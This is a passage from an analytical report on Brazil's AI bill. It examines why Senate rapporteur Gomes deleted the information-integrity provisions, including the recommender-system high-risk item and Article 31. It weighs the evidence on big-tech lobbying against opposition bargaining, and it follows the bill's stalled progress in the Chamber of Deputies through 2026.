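Two days before the committee vote, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the 28 November text, despite what it called setbacks for workers' rights. It warned that powerful industries, including the large technology companies, were trying to weaken the text by cutting the copyright chapter, exempting more stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment, and removing the internet-applications item.

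Data Privacy Brasil defended the item as a rule about algorithms that hold people's attention and time, in situations where recommendations can harm them. This argument has little to do with information integrity, and it is better than the one about disinformation because Rogério's question about who decides what is reliable doesn't apply to it. A company can find out whether its feed keeps fourteen-year-olds awake without anyone judging whether the videos are true. Gomes deleted the whole item, which also removed the duty to look into these harms.

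Martins describes the effect as "shielding platforms from heightened scrutiny and transparency requirements", which is accurate only with the word "heightened". Reporters Without Borders went too far in saying that these systems had left the law's scope, because they had only left the high-risk list.

Zanatta and Rielli wrote for Data Privacy Brasil just after the committee vote. Their section on "possible setbacks" covers the Article 15 criterion, Article 31 and the new Article 77, but not the item. They were urging senators to approve the text on 10 December, which may explain the omission. They judged the text "very" positive overall. They wrote that it still protected fundamental rights and advanced standards for "a fair informational ecosystem", and they asked the deputies to pass it without setbacks.

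Zanatta and Rielli seem to have valued the regulators' power to add high-risk uses more than any single entry on the list. They call keeping that power crucial and describe pressure, "possibly supported by the federal government", to relax the opening words of Article 15. If they are right, the government was less united than its official position suggested. Núcleo also reported a division, with the industry ministry wanting greater legal certainty to attract investment.

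### Whether the integrity deletions weakened the bill

André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology research institute in Recife that belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, was dissatisfied with the bill even before the December deletions. He told Brasil de Fato that its control mechanisms were only "partly sufficient", because many uses were no longer classed as high-risk and many rules had become good practices.

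After the committee vote, he called the integrity deletions one more "dehydration" of the text, but said they might prove harmless because information integrity was still a foundation of the law. He was commenting on the two deleted passages that used the term, in Articles 15 and 31, so his reassurance does not apply to the internet-applications item.

Fernandes is more convincing on Article 15 than on Article 31. A regulator can still add a high-risk use by relying on the remaining criteria and reading them in light of Article 2, at least where Article 77 does not prevent this. But Article 31 imposed a duty that a foundation cannot replace.

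Martins, by contrast, overstates the changes, writing that lawmakers removed most references to information integrity or freedom of expression. Three of the five provisions that mentioned information integrity survived, though they are the weaker ones.

Pereira (2025), in an undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília, concludes that a change that came out of intense political disputes, apparently these deletions, left a serious gap in the law's protection against the manipulation of public opinion during campaigns. Other rules fill part of that gap. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes immediate and severe demands on companies from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 elections. Opposition senators, however, had objected to judges making the rules.

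### Who caused the deletions

The simplest explanation is that Gomes struck a political bargain, giving opposition senators enough to get a consensus. Fernandes, who disliked the result, gave much the same account and did not mention technology companies. He said the deal let the text advance while Gomes's own base, which he called Bolsonarist, was pressing to remove these elements.

Other critics thought the companies mattered a great deal, and the companies certainly had an interest in the outcome. Martins cites an analysis of the November text by the think tank ITS Rio, which counted 56 obligations. More than half applied equally to providers, distributors and the organisations that use AI systems, so a platform had reason to care about the high-risk list whether it had built or bought its recommender system.

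The companies also had a reason to keep quiet. They had campaigned openly against the Fake News Bill, and Google had put a banner on its Brazilian home page. According to Martins, the damage to their reputations led them to change tactics. They avoided opposing the AI bill publicly, and sympathetic senators and outside experts connected to organisations the companies funded made their arguments instead. This would explain why so little direct evidence exists, but it doesn't make up for the lack of it.

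#### The Washington trip and the identical amendments

In March 2024 a Brazilian delegation that included senators and the AI committee's vice-chair travelled to Washington. Martins reports that they met US officials, think-tank representatives and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After the trip, two of the senators submitted dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some identically worded.

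Identical wording suggests a common source, which could have been a company, a trade association, a think tank or the office of one of the two senators. Martins doesn't name the senators or say that their amendments dealt with information integrity. The trip also took place about nine months before Rogério filed the amendments that Gomes used. The vice-chair may have been Marcos Pontes, who held the post in June, but his own objections in December were about other parts of the bill. The trip is good evidence that companies had access to senators working on the bill, but weak evidence that they influenced the December deletions.

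#### What Senate sources told reporters

In the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), Núcleo's reporters quote anonymous sources who took part in or witnessed the bill's revision. Some described Rogério as a spokesperson on the AI committee for the large technology companies. Several said that those companies and their allies had fought the high-risk rules, arguing that the rules could impair recommendation algorithms and limit free expression. Opposition senators made a similar argument in public.

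In the 11 December article, sources in the Senate called it "common knowledge" that technology companies draft amendments for senators. The reporters acknowledged that this is hard to trace through public information. They had asked for the lists of visitors to the Senate on 3, 4 and 5 December, which would have shown only who entered the building. The Senate's security department refused, classifying visitors' names as personal data. The Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

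Zanatta provided the most useful testimony because he spoke under his own name. He said that negotiations with companies over the final text had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping information integrity in at least some sections. He was a committed supporter of the bill, not a neutral observer, but if his account is accurate, companies were bargaining over information integrity itself and not just over copyright or costs.

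The two Núcleo articles differ on what Gomes did with Rogério's proposals. In the first, he rejects the amendment on "specific legislation" but credits it with improvements to the text. In the second, he accepts a Rogério amendment that removed recommender systems from the high-risk list. Both may be correct, because Rogério filed more than one amendment and the first article seems to describe the revision of 3 December. If so, the internet-applications item had been removed by 3 December, a day after the deadline for amendments, and Article 77 was a further concession two days later.

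#### Whether Rogério wrote his own amendment

Neither Martins nor Núcleo identifies who drafted Rogério's amendments, and neither produces a company draft that matches his wording or a witness who says he received one. The anonymous description of him as a spokesperson is about whose interests he served, and he could have served them with a text his own staff wrote.

His other amendments give some indirect evidence. Zanatta and Rielli record that he also tried to remove the copyright rules, citing the subject's complexity, and the worker protections, which he considered bureaucratic. Neither proposal had much to do with free speech, and both would have pleased industry. But a pro-business conservative might have proposed all of this without a lobbyist's help.

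Gomes gave way on speech but rejected the amendments on copyright and workers. The censorship argument may therefore have succeeded where business interests alone would have failed. The comparison is imperfect because, on copyright, Gomes also had to consider a public letter from famous artists, including Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Industry had won a concession without the censorship argument in November, when Gomes removed rules on mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industry.

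In public Rogério cited only freedom of expression, and he told Agência Brasil he was pleased that Gomes had found common ground amid great disagreement. None of the three articles on lobbying includes a response from him or from a platform to the claims about drafting. The industry ministry did respond, telling Núcleo that the confederation had presented proposals to the ministry and directly to the Senate, that these were not fully accepted, and that the ministry had taken part in the process to improve the bill. The Brazilian Software Companies Association and other business groups had openly criticised the bill, but over copyright rules that they said could make AI development in Brazil "unfeasible".

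Opposition pressure is enough to explain the deletions. Company lobbying probably added to that pressure, but how much is unknown, and the claim that a technology company wrote Rogério's amendment is unproved. Proving it would not settle whether the censorship objection was sound. A senator could believe the objection even though companies had commercial reasons to make it.

### The special committee and its hearings

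When the bill left the Senate, the deputies' views on information integrity were unknown. Zanatta pointed out in December 2024 that they had barely commented on it. Martins expected a harder fight in the Chamber because Donald Trump had returned to the US presidency and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised to work with him against governments "pushing to censor more". Civil-society groups were already preparing for stronger pressure from companies and opposition politicians.

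The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a Senate committee meeting. Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party became rapporteur, and Luísa Canziani chaired the committee. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) sets out their plan to hold public hearings from June to September, after which Ribeiro would write his report and the committee would debate it and vote.

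The hearings kept roughly to schedule, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counts twelve between 20 May and 30 September. One covered generative AI, copyright and information integrity together, after six deputies had filed a total of eight requests, according to a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados. Information integrity therefore remained on the agenda after the Senate's compromise, alongside the copyright rules that business groups most wanted to change.

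The later stages fell behind schedule. The committee was still holding seminars on 24 November 2025, when it met in Fortaleza, according to Carneiro and Fernandes's (2025) summary in *Informação Técnica*.

The executive sent Congress a separate proposal on how the SIA would work. IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), from a Brazilian lawyers' institute, explains that the proposal would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence and determine who sits on the system's two committees, one for regulation and innovation and one for experts and scientists. It would also change parts of the AI bill. The proposal matters to the censorship dispute because Girão had feared the executive's influence over the rules, and the executive was now proposing who should sit on those committees.

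### Delays in 2026

By June 2026 Ribeiro had still not finished his report. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and said the text was still being prepared. Before going ahead, he also wanted an understanding with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes.

Motta's condition probably makes it harder to restore the internet-applications item or Article 31. Gomes dropped both in a deal to get the bill through the Senate, and the deputies would need senators to reopen it. The condition could equally discourage deputies from removing the remaining references to information integrity, which the government had insisted on keeping.

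In July, Startupi reported that Congress had put off the vote until after Brazil's October elections. The delay may disrupt any agreement between the two houses, because two-thirds of the Senate's seats are up for election and the new Congress takes office in February 2027.

The bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Its exact status in December is less certain, but there is no sign that the deputies have voted on it. It is unclear whether any of the attached proposals would restore or remove the information-integrity provisions, or whether deputies have discussed the censorship charge. Unless the Chamber approves different wording, the Senate's text remains the basis for the law.
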